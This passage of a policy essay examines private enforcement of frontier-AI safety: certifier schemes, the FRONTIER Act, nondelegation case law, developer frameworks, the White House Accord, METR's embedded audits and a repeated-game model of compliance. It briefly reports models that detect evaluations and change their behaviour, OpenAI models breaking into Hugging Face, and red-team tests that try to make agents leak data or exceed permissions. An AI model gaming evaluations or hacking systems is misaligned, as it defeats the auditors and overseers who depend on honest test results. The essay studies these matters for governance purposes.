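D might lose its certificate for releasing the model, and it would then face lawsuits if a terrorist used the model. That is a real sanction for a company with a lot of money to lose. But a developer that never joined would have no certificate to lose and would stay under ordinary tort law. Ball sees the freedom not to join as an advantage. Developers could compare private governance with the existing system and choose whichever works better for them, though the public might judge the two differently.

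### What legislatures have done so far

The non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, turned his proposal into model legislation. Bills of this kind call the private bodies independent verification organisations. Fathom wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have protected developers from tort claims if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in this year's session, according to the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut enacted a milder version in the spring. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a multi-year pilot, and their certificates will help a company in court without making it immune. Virginia has told a state commission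 to study the idea.

The most ambitious bill is the federal FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July to replace their earlier draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification mandatory for the biggest companies. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years would have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would get access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would have two weeks to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier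 would then have a week to give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

The bill defines an acceptable level of risk as one that the model's expected benefits outweigh. The threshold in D's framework instead rules out certain releases however useful the model is. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, explains that a separate auditor would check whether each large developer follows its own framework. So the auditor might find that D had broken its framework while the verifier found that the model's expected benefits outweighed its risks.

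Some in the industry have complained that the bill's June draft went too far. A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called its auditing regime "aggressive". Other critics think verifiers would be too lenient because of who hires them.

### What the licence changes

A licence partly answers Kant's objection to private rule-making. Under the FRONTIER Act, D could trace the verifier's power back through the Commerce Department to Congress. Ball makes the same point about his own scheme, in which the private bodies get all their authority from the government commission.

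| Arrangement | Who sets the goal? | Who writes the detailed tests? | Who can remove the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | The standards organisation | The standards organisation | Nobody, though developers can stop using its standards |
| Clark and Hadfield's market | The government | The private regulator | The government |
| Ball's scheme | The legislature, in general terms | The private body | The commission |
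| FRONTIER Act | Congress | The verifier, in a plan that the Commerce Department must approve | The Commerce Department |

The public has less control over the tests than over the goal. Kantians reserve choices such as weighing a model's benefits against its risks for a public body. Congress would make that choice in a single sentence, and a private verifier would mostly decide how the sentence applies to D. The department's approval of the verifier's plan would make up for this only if officials understood such plans well enough to reject a bad one, but Cordelli warns that governments lose their expertise when they hand work to private firms.

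Revocation matters because it makes the enforcer accountable. With no licence to lose, a group of D's rivals that judges D carelessly can go on judging other companies the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would lose its licence if it misled the department, lost its independence or ignored its own plan. This would protect D from a careless verifier and the public from one too close to D.

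How D could appeal depends on the design. The FRONTIER Act does not let a verifier fine D. The federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would have to sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per day of violation, so D could put its case to a judge before paying anything. In a market with several licensed regulators, D could also switch to another one. Switching would protect D from an incompetent or vindictive regulator, but D could just as easily use it to escape a regulator that was right.

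The authority a licence gives is also limited by territory. A standards organisation can draw members from any country, while the Commerce Department can compel only companies within American jurisdiction. Ball replies that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do. One verifier could in principle hold licences from several governments and apply the same tests under each. But it would have official authority over a foreign developer only if one of those governments had jurisdiction over that developer.

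### Developers that choose their own referee

Under most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays the organisation that judges it. The essay in AI Frontiers argues that this gives verifiers a financial reason to keep standards low. A strict verifier may lose its client to a rival, and there are few other clients. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge this risk and cite the credit-rating agencies of the 2008 financial crisis as a warning.

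Ball's answer is to make developers share the consequences of choosing a lenient certifier. Suppose that developers A and B both choose the most lenient certifier on the market, and B's model then causes a major disaster. If the commission revokes that certifier's licence, A loses its immunity as well. A therefore has a reason to avoid lenient certifiers from the start.

The threat has weaknesses. Carrying it out would expose every other client of the failed body to lawsuits, including companies that did nothing wrong, and officials might hesitate to do that to half the industry. A would also be weighing a guaranteed saving today against a disaster that may never happen. And the commission is most likely to discover the leniency after people have been hurt.

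Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had passed turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then ignored. A verifier with doubts about D would therefore have a strong reason to put them in writing. It might also list every conceivable fault to protect itself, which would make the serious ones harder to find. The bill would also have the Commerce Department write conflict-of-interest rules and examine how verifiers are funded.

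Under all of these measures, the developer still chooses its verifier. The government could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no verifier could win business by pleasing D. But developers would then lose the freedom to leave a bad verifier, which would remove much of the competition that Clark and Hadfield, like Ball, are counting on.

### Immunity at the victims' expense

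Immunity from lawsuits takes legal claims away from people who never agreed to give them up. If a terrorist uses D's certified model to kill someone, the victim's family loses its claim against D because a private body issued a certificate. Locke thought that only victims, or people acting for them, had a right to reparation. D and its certifier clearly cannot agree between themselves to cancel that right. A legislature may have the authority to cancel it, which is another thing the state adds to Ball's scheme, but it needs a good reason.

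An article in Noema argues for the opposite change in the law, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Companies take more risks when they don't have to pay for the consequences. The article adds that victims already have difficulty holding developers liable, because they must prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, and few precautions are well established in such a new field.

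Ball's comparison with the telephone also fits D badly. A phone company does not test whether its network gives expert advice on biological weapons, and it has no practical way to stop calls about them without listening to everyone. D ran the test, saw the result and had promised to wait for safeguards. Ball could reply that D was reckless and that his scheme would therefore deny it immunity anyway. The harder case is a developer that met all of its certifier's requirements when those requirements were too weak.

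Ball is open to limiting the immunity as a compromise. It could stop above a threshold of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, or become a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. Connecticut's pilot also leaves the final decision to a court. These versions give developers less reason to join, as Ball admits about the presumption, but they let victims challenge a carelessly issued certificate.

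### Insurers in place of referees

The AI Frontiers essay proposes replacing the hired verifier with an insurer. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would have to pay when a developer was liable for harm caused by its model. Unlike a verifier, which receives its fee whether or not it is right, an insurer that misjudged D would lose its own money. It would therefore have reason to inspect D's tests, raise the premium if they were poor and refuse cover if D went ahead without safeguards.

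Insurers may also care about harms that developers overlook. In a post, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a homeowner who makes their house fire-resistant. This also protects the neighbours, because fire is less likely to spread, but the owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit, while a company that insures the whole street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

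This plan depends on insurers being able to judge the risk, and many doubt they can. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a Financial Times report that AIG and other insurers have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. One insurer called the technology too much of a "black box". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that the main problem is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety measures those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security and did little to reduce the risk they were charging for.

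A legal duty to insure would help with part of this, since D could no longer operate without opening its records to some insurer. It would not help with very large disasters. An insurer with $10 billion can lose only that much, so a $1 trillion disaster caused by D's model would be no worse for it than a $10 billion one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests bringing in other investors through catastrophe bonds. They would put up money in advance, earn regular payments from the developer and lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. That would increase the money available to cover damage, but the total would still fall far short of the harm in the worst cases.

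Insurers would also need liability to insure against. If a legislature adopted in full the immunity Ball proposes, D's insurer would have little reason to worry about terrorists, because their victims could not sue D.

An insurer that could keep D out of business by refusing cover would be a private enforcer whose power came from the state, like a licensed verifier. If only two or three companies offered the insurance, D would need a way to challenge an unfair refusal. The insurer's losses would give it a reason to assess D's risk accurately, but no reason to be fair to a small developer whose premiums did not justify an inspection.

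### How far Congress may hand over public power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American constitutional law, Congress can let a private regulator use federal power only if a public agency keeps control over it. The doctrine does not affect a cloud company that drops D under its own contract, because the government has delegated no power to it.

The best-known case involved a group rather like a developers' consortium. A 1935 law let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this provision down, objecting that it gave some coal companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later the Court upheld a new law that let producers only propose prices, which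 a public commission could approve or change.

Congress has since used the same approach for stockbrokers. Their regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), is a private body that writes rules and disciplines its members, but the federal Securities and Exchange Commission can rewrite those rules. Opponents continue to challenge FINRA's powers in court. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the commission had reviewed the decision. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled against a firm's owner who said FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. The judges also questioned whether FINRA and the commission may try such cases without a jury, as InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports.

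The horseracing cases cover in more detail what a private enforcer may do. In 2020 Congress authorised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could not reject a rule merely because it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a horseshoe rule, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this put the private body above the public one. Congress then let the FTC change any of the rules, and the court accepted that this solved the problem with rulemaking.

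The court still objects to the enforcement. Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* on 11 June that the authority can investigate people, search their property, fine them and sue them without the FTC's approval. In one case, the authority's private investigators searched a vet's trailer, where he had left two buckets of a newly banned substance, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative judge and the FTC can review such penalties afterwards, but Duncan thinks that is too late. He compares it to a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers as long as the mayor can review the fines, where anyone would say the club was enforcing the law.

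Other courts disagree. The Sixth Circuit has upheld the horseracing law twice, and according to its opinion, quoted in TDN's *Sixth Circuit Affirms HISA's Constitutionality A Second Time*, the Eighth Circuit took the same view. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter. It paused an earlier version of the Fifth Circuit's ruling in October 2024, as Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket* records, and in June 2025 it told the court to reconsider in light of a newer case. The Fifth Circuit reached the same conclusion again. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) predicts that the dispute will return to the Supreme Court, and the Court's docket for *No. 25-1325* (2026) lists a petition from the Sixth Circuit case, with the other side's response still due in July.

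The disagreement resembles the one between Kant and his critics. The Fifth Circuit requires a public official to be in charge of any decision to search a trailer or impose a fine, while the Sixth Circuit requires only that a public agency have final authority.

The FRONTIER Act would probably pass either test, because its verifiers inspect and report while public officials decide whether to sue or issue an order. A regulatory market in which private regulators fined developers on their own initiative would be at serious risk of being struck down in the Fifth Circuit. Ball's scheme is harder to classify. His commission would have no broad power to make rules, and the horseracing law failed in 2022 because the FTC lacked a similar power. Developers would at least join voluntarily, but victims would lose their right to sue without having agreed to it. If a state adopted the scheme, the limits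 on delegation would come mainly from that state's own constitution.

Courts may yet adopt a stricter rule. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, Berry (2026) argued on 3 December that the directors of a private body with government power need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument as applied to the horseracing authority, because Supreme Court precedent treats the authority as private. If courts accepted Berry's view and held that AI verifiers use government power, the government would have to appoint their directors. The verifiers would gain a clearer public mandate but lose much of the independence from politics that their supporters want.

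## Whether developers' promises and outside audits amount to enforcement

No federal law yet licenses private regulators for AI. In the meantime, most checks on frontier models in the United States come from promises that developers make about their own conduct and from outsiders they invite to look. These can be useful without being enforcement, which involves five functions:

1. setting the rule
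2. detecting a breach
3. judging whether it really was a breach
4. imposing a sanction or stopping the conduct
5. hearing an appeal

The legislature sets a speed limit, a police officer detects a driver breaking it, a court judges the breach and imposes a fine, and a higher court hears any appeal. The driver does none of these things. A system without appeals can still enforce a rule, though it will treat some people unfairly. Enforcement also requires penalties, because a driver who never pays a fine can keep speeding.

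*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a similar test to compare six ways of governing AI. The test is whether outsiders can observe what a company does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the answer is unsatisfactory. American regulation of medical devices gets the top rating. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI devices before anyone may sell them, keeps a database of harmful events, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. The six cases also include developers' voluntary commitments, because they are what governs the most capable AI systems in practice.

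### How developer frameworks work

Anthropic published the first developer framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and its main competitors later published their own. Each framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If tests show that a model has reached one, the company must have safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests or better protection against theft of the model, before it continues.

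Meta's 2025 framework rated a model "high" risk if it would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack but would not be enough to make the attack possible. The rating was "critical" if the model would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) objects that terms like "significant" leave too much to the company's interpretation. Meta also required safeguards only if a model had every capability an attack would need, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had some of them. The same model could therefore trigger a pause at one company and go on sale at another.

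The developer performs nearly all the functions itself. It writes the thresholds, runs the tests, decides what the results mean and chooses whether to hold the model back. At Google DeepMind, an internal council reviews how the company applies its framework. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's managers therefore have to make their case to the trust, but no outside body has to agree to a change.

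### Revisions and lapses

Some companies have said in advance when they might relax their frameworks. Ayobami points to a footnote in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or came close to passing, a threshold without adequate safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025 and promised to tell the public if it used the clause.

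Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to hold back a model, and if necessary to pause training, until it had the safeguards that the model's capabilities required. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations. TIME reported that Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

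Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In return for the weaker promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on its models' risks and, in some cases, having outsiders review them.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, for the reasons Rosenbacke and colleagues give against pausing alone. But a safety threshold matters most when companies are competing, since a company with no rivals has little reason to rush. If D's framework had a similar escape clause, D could release its model and truthfully say it had kept its promise.

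Google's best-known lapse was releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it falls short. Ayobami contrasts the missing card with Google's commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. A Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental, had already tested the model for safety, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release.

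The public could already use the model during those three weeks, so critics had a good case that the commitment applied. Google disagreed, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide. The delay may have done no harm, but developers can choose when their duty to report begins if they are free to call a release experimental.

Warnings inside a company can fail too. The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about cybersecurity months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball relays the newspaper's account, based on company emails, that executives pressed for faster testing and that the models did not get adequate security checks. On this account, people at OpenAI detected the problem, but the people who could act on the warning were also in a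 hurry to finish.

### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September is meant to make such warnings harder to ignore. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

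1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and are supposed to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
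4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Zuckerberg and Amodei each described the accord as a start.

The text does not provide for the companies to police each other, although President Trump said they would. It states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Google gets no right to inspect OpenAI, and Nvidia does not promise to stop selling chips to a company that breaks its commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign. The regular meetings could lead to common standards, though competition law may limit what rivals can agree there.

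The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set some, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, report:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a plan for its technical controls |
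| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 (an aim only) | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors will start a month before the companies must have any minimum standards to audit, which is a little odd. The accord sets no date for finishing an audit and names no one to enforce it. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that the signatories have not defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

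It also contains no threshold for dangerous capabilities. D could sign it, hire an auditor, set up the committee and still release the model that failed its test. The auditor might report the failure, and the committee would then have to make sure D fixed it. But the committee would consist of D's own directors, who would decide whether D had done enough.

The government has hinted at firmer enforcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force's leaders warned AI companies that late reporting of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them, and the task force's first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The task force is building a system for companies to report incidents, which would help with detection. *CFR outlines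 priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that its chair, Jay Clayton, may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation might do things that nobody does under the accord, if members gave it the power to penalise them.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have each gone further than the accord requires by letting outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's partner is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants this because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some details would help criminals or competitors, so it shows those details to evaluators who can tell the public what they conclude.

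Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Sizov (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood with employee-level access"). Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

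In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

Having four assessors makes OpenAI less vulnerable to any one assessor's poor judgement or blind spots. But dividing the work creates a risk that each will find its own part satisfactory while nobody sees how the parts fit together. METR's broad access at Anthropic makes that mistake less likely, though six people cannot follow everything at a large company. Anthropic's publication terms look better for the public. "Confidential information" could cover much more than a short list of categories, and a delay can matter a lot when companies release new models every few weeks. If D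 persuaded its assessor to wait two months before reporting the failed test, customers would already be using the model.

METR's earlier work on Anthropic's risk reports shows some of what an evaluator can achieve. In August Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that a private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

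Anthropic's public statement gave a more reassuring impression than the private figures did, though it was not false. Readers learned this only because METR had seen both. They still had to trust METR, since much of the evidence remained secret. METR also could not make Anthropic address the difference.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to bank regulators who station examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly misleading. A bank examiner represents a government agency that can give the bank orders, while Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same shared research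 centre as METR. An accountant with such ties to a client would often have to withdraw.

SE Gyges is right about authority, and the arrangement sits awkwardly with Anthropic's own idea of independence. The company thinks evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet the METR team works in its offices on its computers. But the essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the objection by letting METR publish without a veto and complain about removals. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, METR could say so, and the company would have to explain itself. METR can therefore check what Anthropic tells the public, but not what it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) relays another useful point from Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, that expertise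 and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### How much an audit can establish

Employee-like access is unusual. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found in January that most outside assessments of AI relied on public information and products. When developers allowed more, they usually did so under private contracts, and could strongly influence what the assessors examined, when they did it and what they published. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

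| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
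| AAL-3 | Greater confidence still, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose that D hires an auditor to review its tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons. At the lowest level, the auditor might examine results that D supplied and find nothing wrong, because D had left out the worst ones. At the next level, the auditor could also interview the staff who ran the tests and read the records of the meeting that approved the release. Hiding the worst results would then be much harder, but still possible if enough people kept quiet. METR's access to Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first.

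Honest companies can mislead auditors too. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's internal data and training records does not solve this problem. Audits also go out of date. Developers change their models and the software around them so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They recommend that each audit state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

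An auditor also needs a rule to audit against. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check companies against their own stated policies, any applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If D's policy is weak and no regulation applies, the audit will be only as demanding as what the auditor counts as best practice. Under their proposal, companies would show full reports to their boards, with shorter versions for the public, and would have a chance to correct factual errors. This helps a company that an auditor has misjudged, but it isn't an appeal, because the auditor decides whether to accept the correction.

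The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of work, so they have an interest in seeing more of it. But they are frank about its current limits, and the two levels they call infeasible are the ones a sceptical public would most want.

### Certificates that companies can buy

An auditor's report may be long, technical and heavily redacted by the company. A certificate is easier for customers to understand, and the certifier can revoke it.

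In 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance, launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks such as answering customers' complaints or writing software. The company that sells the agent pays for the certification. An approved auditor reviews the seller's policies and controls, and testers try to make the agent leak private data, give harmful or invented answers, or take actions it has no permission to take. The certificate lasts a year, and the seller must repeat the technical tests every three months to keep it.

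The repeated tests partly solve the problem of audits going out of date. But AIUC-1 mainly addresses whether an agent is safe for a business customer to use in its own company. A hospital that buys D's appointment-booking agent wants to know that the agent will not reveal patients' records. It has much less reason to ask whether D's newest model could help a stranger make a weapon, since the hospital would be no more exposed to an attack than anyone else.

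Another certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic has held one since January 2025. Auditors check that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, but the standard does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so D could meet it and still release a dangerous model.

If large buyers insist on AIUC-1, or insurers charge more without it, a small seller of agents that lost its certificate could lose most of its business. D would lose less, because it earns money from many products and customers choose it mainly for what its models can do. D could also apply to another certifier. Certification is the only arrangement here that lets an outsider impose a sanction directly, but it works best on the companies that most need the certificate, which are seldom the ones building the most dangerous models.

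### Who performs each function

| Arrangement | Sets the rule | Detects a breach | Judges it | Imposes a sanction or stops the conduct | Hears an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer framework | The developer | The developer's testers | The developer's managers or board | The same managers or board | Nobody outside the company |
| White House Accord | The signatories in outline; each company in detail | The internal team and the auditor | The company's board committee | The company's board; no outsider | Nobody |
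| METR at Anthropic | Mostly Anthropic | METR and Anthropic's staff | METR, in a published opinion | Anthropic; METR can only publish | Nobody, though either side can reply in public |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Mostly OpenAI | The assessors, each within its scope | The assessors, in published opinions | OpenAI; the assessors can only publish | Nobody, though either side can reply in public |
| AIUC-1 | The company behind the standard | The auditor and testers | The auditor | The certifier, by refusing or withdrawing the certificate | The certifier, if it offers a review |
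| FDA rules for medical devices, for comparison | Congress and the FDA | FDA reviewers and reports of harm | The FDA | The FDA | The courts |

Outsiders have become much more involved in detection during 2026 and increasingly publish their own judgements, but they have gained almost no power to act on those judgements. This makes the arrangements easy to justify, since METR does only what Anthropic has invited it to do at the company, and accepting an invitation requires no public authority. It also means the arrangements will work least well with a developer that does not want them.

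### A promise that its maker can rewrite

Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that whoever can impose an obligation can also cancel it, so "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". On this view, D's framework only states what D currently intends, so D breaks no rule if it lowers the threshold the night before the release.

Defenders of frameworks can reply that other people give these promises force, even if those people cannot stop a company from changing its promises. Publicity is the most obvious way. Once D has published a threshold, journalists, employees and customers can compare it with what D does, and they can see if D weakens it. Publicity has some effect. Google did publish its model card, and Anthropic offered more disclosure when it gave up its stricter commitments.

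But embarrassment is a weak deterrent when a great deal of money is at stake. Seven months after Anthropic relaxed its policy, its leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu notes. Investors evidently did not abandon the company, though it might have done even better if it had kept the old policy. Bad publicity also falls hardest on the companies that promise most, because a developer that never published a threshold cannot be embarrassed by lowering it.

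Contracts can bind a developer more firmly than its own framework, because it cannot rewrite them alone. If D promised a large customer that it would keep to the threshold in its current framework, later lowering the threshold would not release it from the contract. But it is hard to find someone with a reason to insist on such a term. A customer will bargain hard over an agent that might lose the customer's data, but the people whom a biological weapon might kill are not buying anything from D, so they have nothing to bargain with.

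Boards have the most direct power, since directors can stop a release, but they depend on other people's cooperation. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was not about a breach of a safety framework, and the directors may have handled it badly. But a board that wanted to halt D's most profitable product would face the same pressure from employees and investors, whose shares would fall in value. The independent committees in the White House Accord may be more willing to act if their members own no shares and have the auditor's report. They will find it harder to do nothing if the report is also public.

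The law also gives developers' promises some force. A company that tells customers it follows its framework when it does not may be deceiving them, and the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Publicly traded companies also face lawsuits if they mislead investors. The new state laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose their frameworks and, in Illinois, to comply with them. Duball notes that when President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

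These laws penalize a company much more for breaking its promise in secret than for weakening it openly. If D announces on Monday that it has lowered its threshold and releases the model on Tuesday, it has deceived nobody. A framework backed by these laws therefore commits D more firmly to being honest about its risks than to limiting them.

That commitment is still worth having. If D has to announce a weaker threshold, a certifier can withdraw its certificate, a cloud company can reconsider its contract and a legislature can see that it needs to act. But the threshold does not restrain D unless one of them acts. D could bind itself more tightly by promising that any weaker threshold will take effect only after six months, and never for a model it has already tested. If D put that promise into its contract with the cloud company, the company would have a right to hold D to it, but would need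 a court to enforce that right if D refused.

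## Whether private enforcement can last without a state

People keep many agreements that no court would enforce. A grocer may give regular customers honest weight less because he fears an inspector than because cheating them of a few pence today could lose him years of sales. D might keep its safety promises for the same reason, if it expects to need its suppliers and competitors for a long time. Game theorists study this kind of restraint with repeated games, and a small example shows roughly when rival developers could hold each other to a standard on their own.

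### A repeated game between two developers

Suppose D has one rival, E. In each round, which might be the time between one major model and the next, each decides whether to comply with a safety standard. The table gives D's profit and then E's, in invented units.

| | E complies | E cheats |
|---|---|---|
| D complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| D cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a company does better by cheating whatever the other company does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. If both reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

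Repetition gives E a threat. It can comply until it finds out that D has cheated and then stop complying for good, which leaves both companies with 1 in every later round. The force of the threat depends on how much D cares about those later rounds. The discount factor, *d*, measures this. If *d* is 0.9, a unit of profit in the next round is worth 0.9 units now. If E takes *k* rounds to detect the cheating, D earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round afterwards. Complying is at least as profitable for D if

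3 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 5(1 − *d*ᵏ) / (1 − *d*) + *d*ᵏ / (1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of earning 3 forever, and the right side is the value of cheating. The condition simplifies to *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

If E detects cheating after one round, D complies as long as its discount factor, *d*, is at least 0.5. If detection takes three rounds, *d* must be at least about 0.79, because D earns extra profit for three rounds before it loses anything. A company with a discount factor of 0.9 would comply in both cases.

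If there is also a 20 per cent chance after each round that the race ends for good, perhaps because one company has pulled too far ahead to be caught, the next round happens with a probability of only 0.8. D's discount factor therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. D will still comply if E takes one or two rounds to detect cheating, but will cheat if detection takes three, because 0.72³ is only about 0.37. Without the risk of the race ending, D would have complied even if detection took six rounds.

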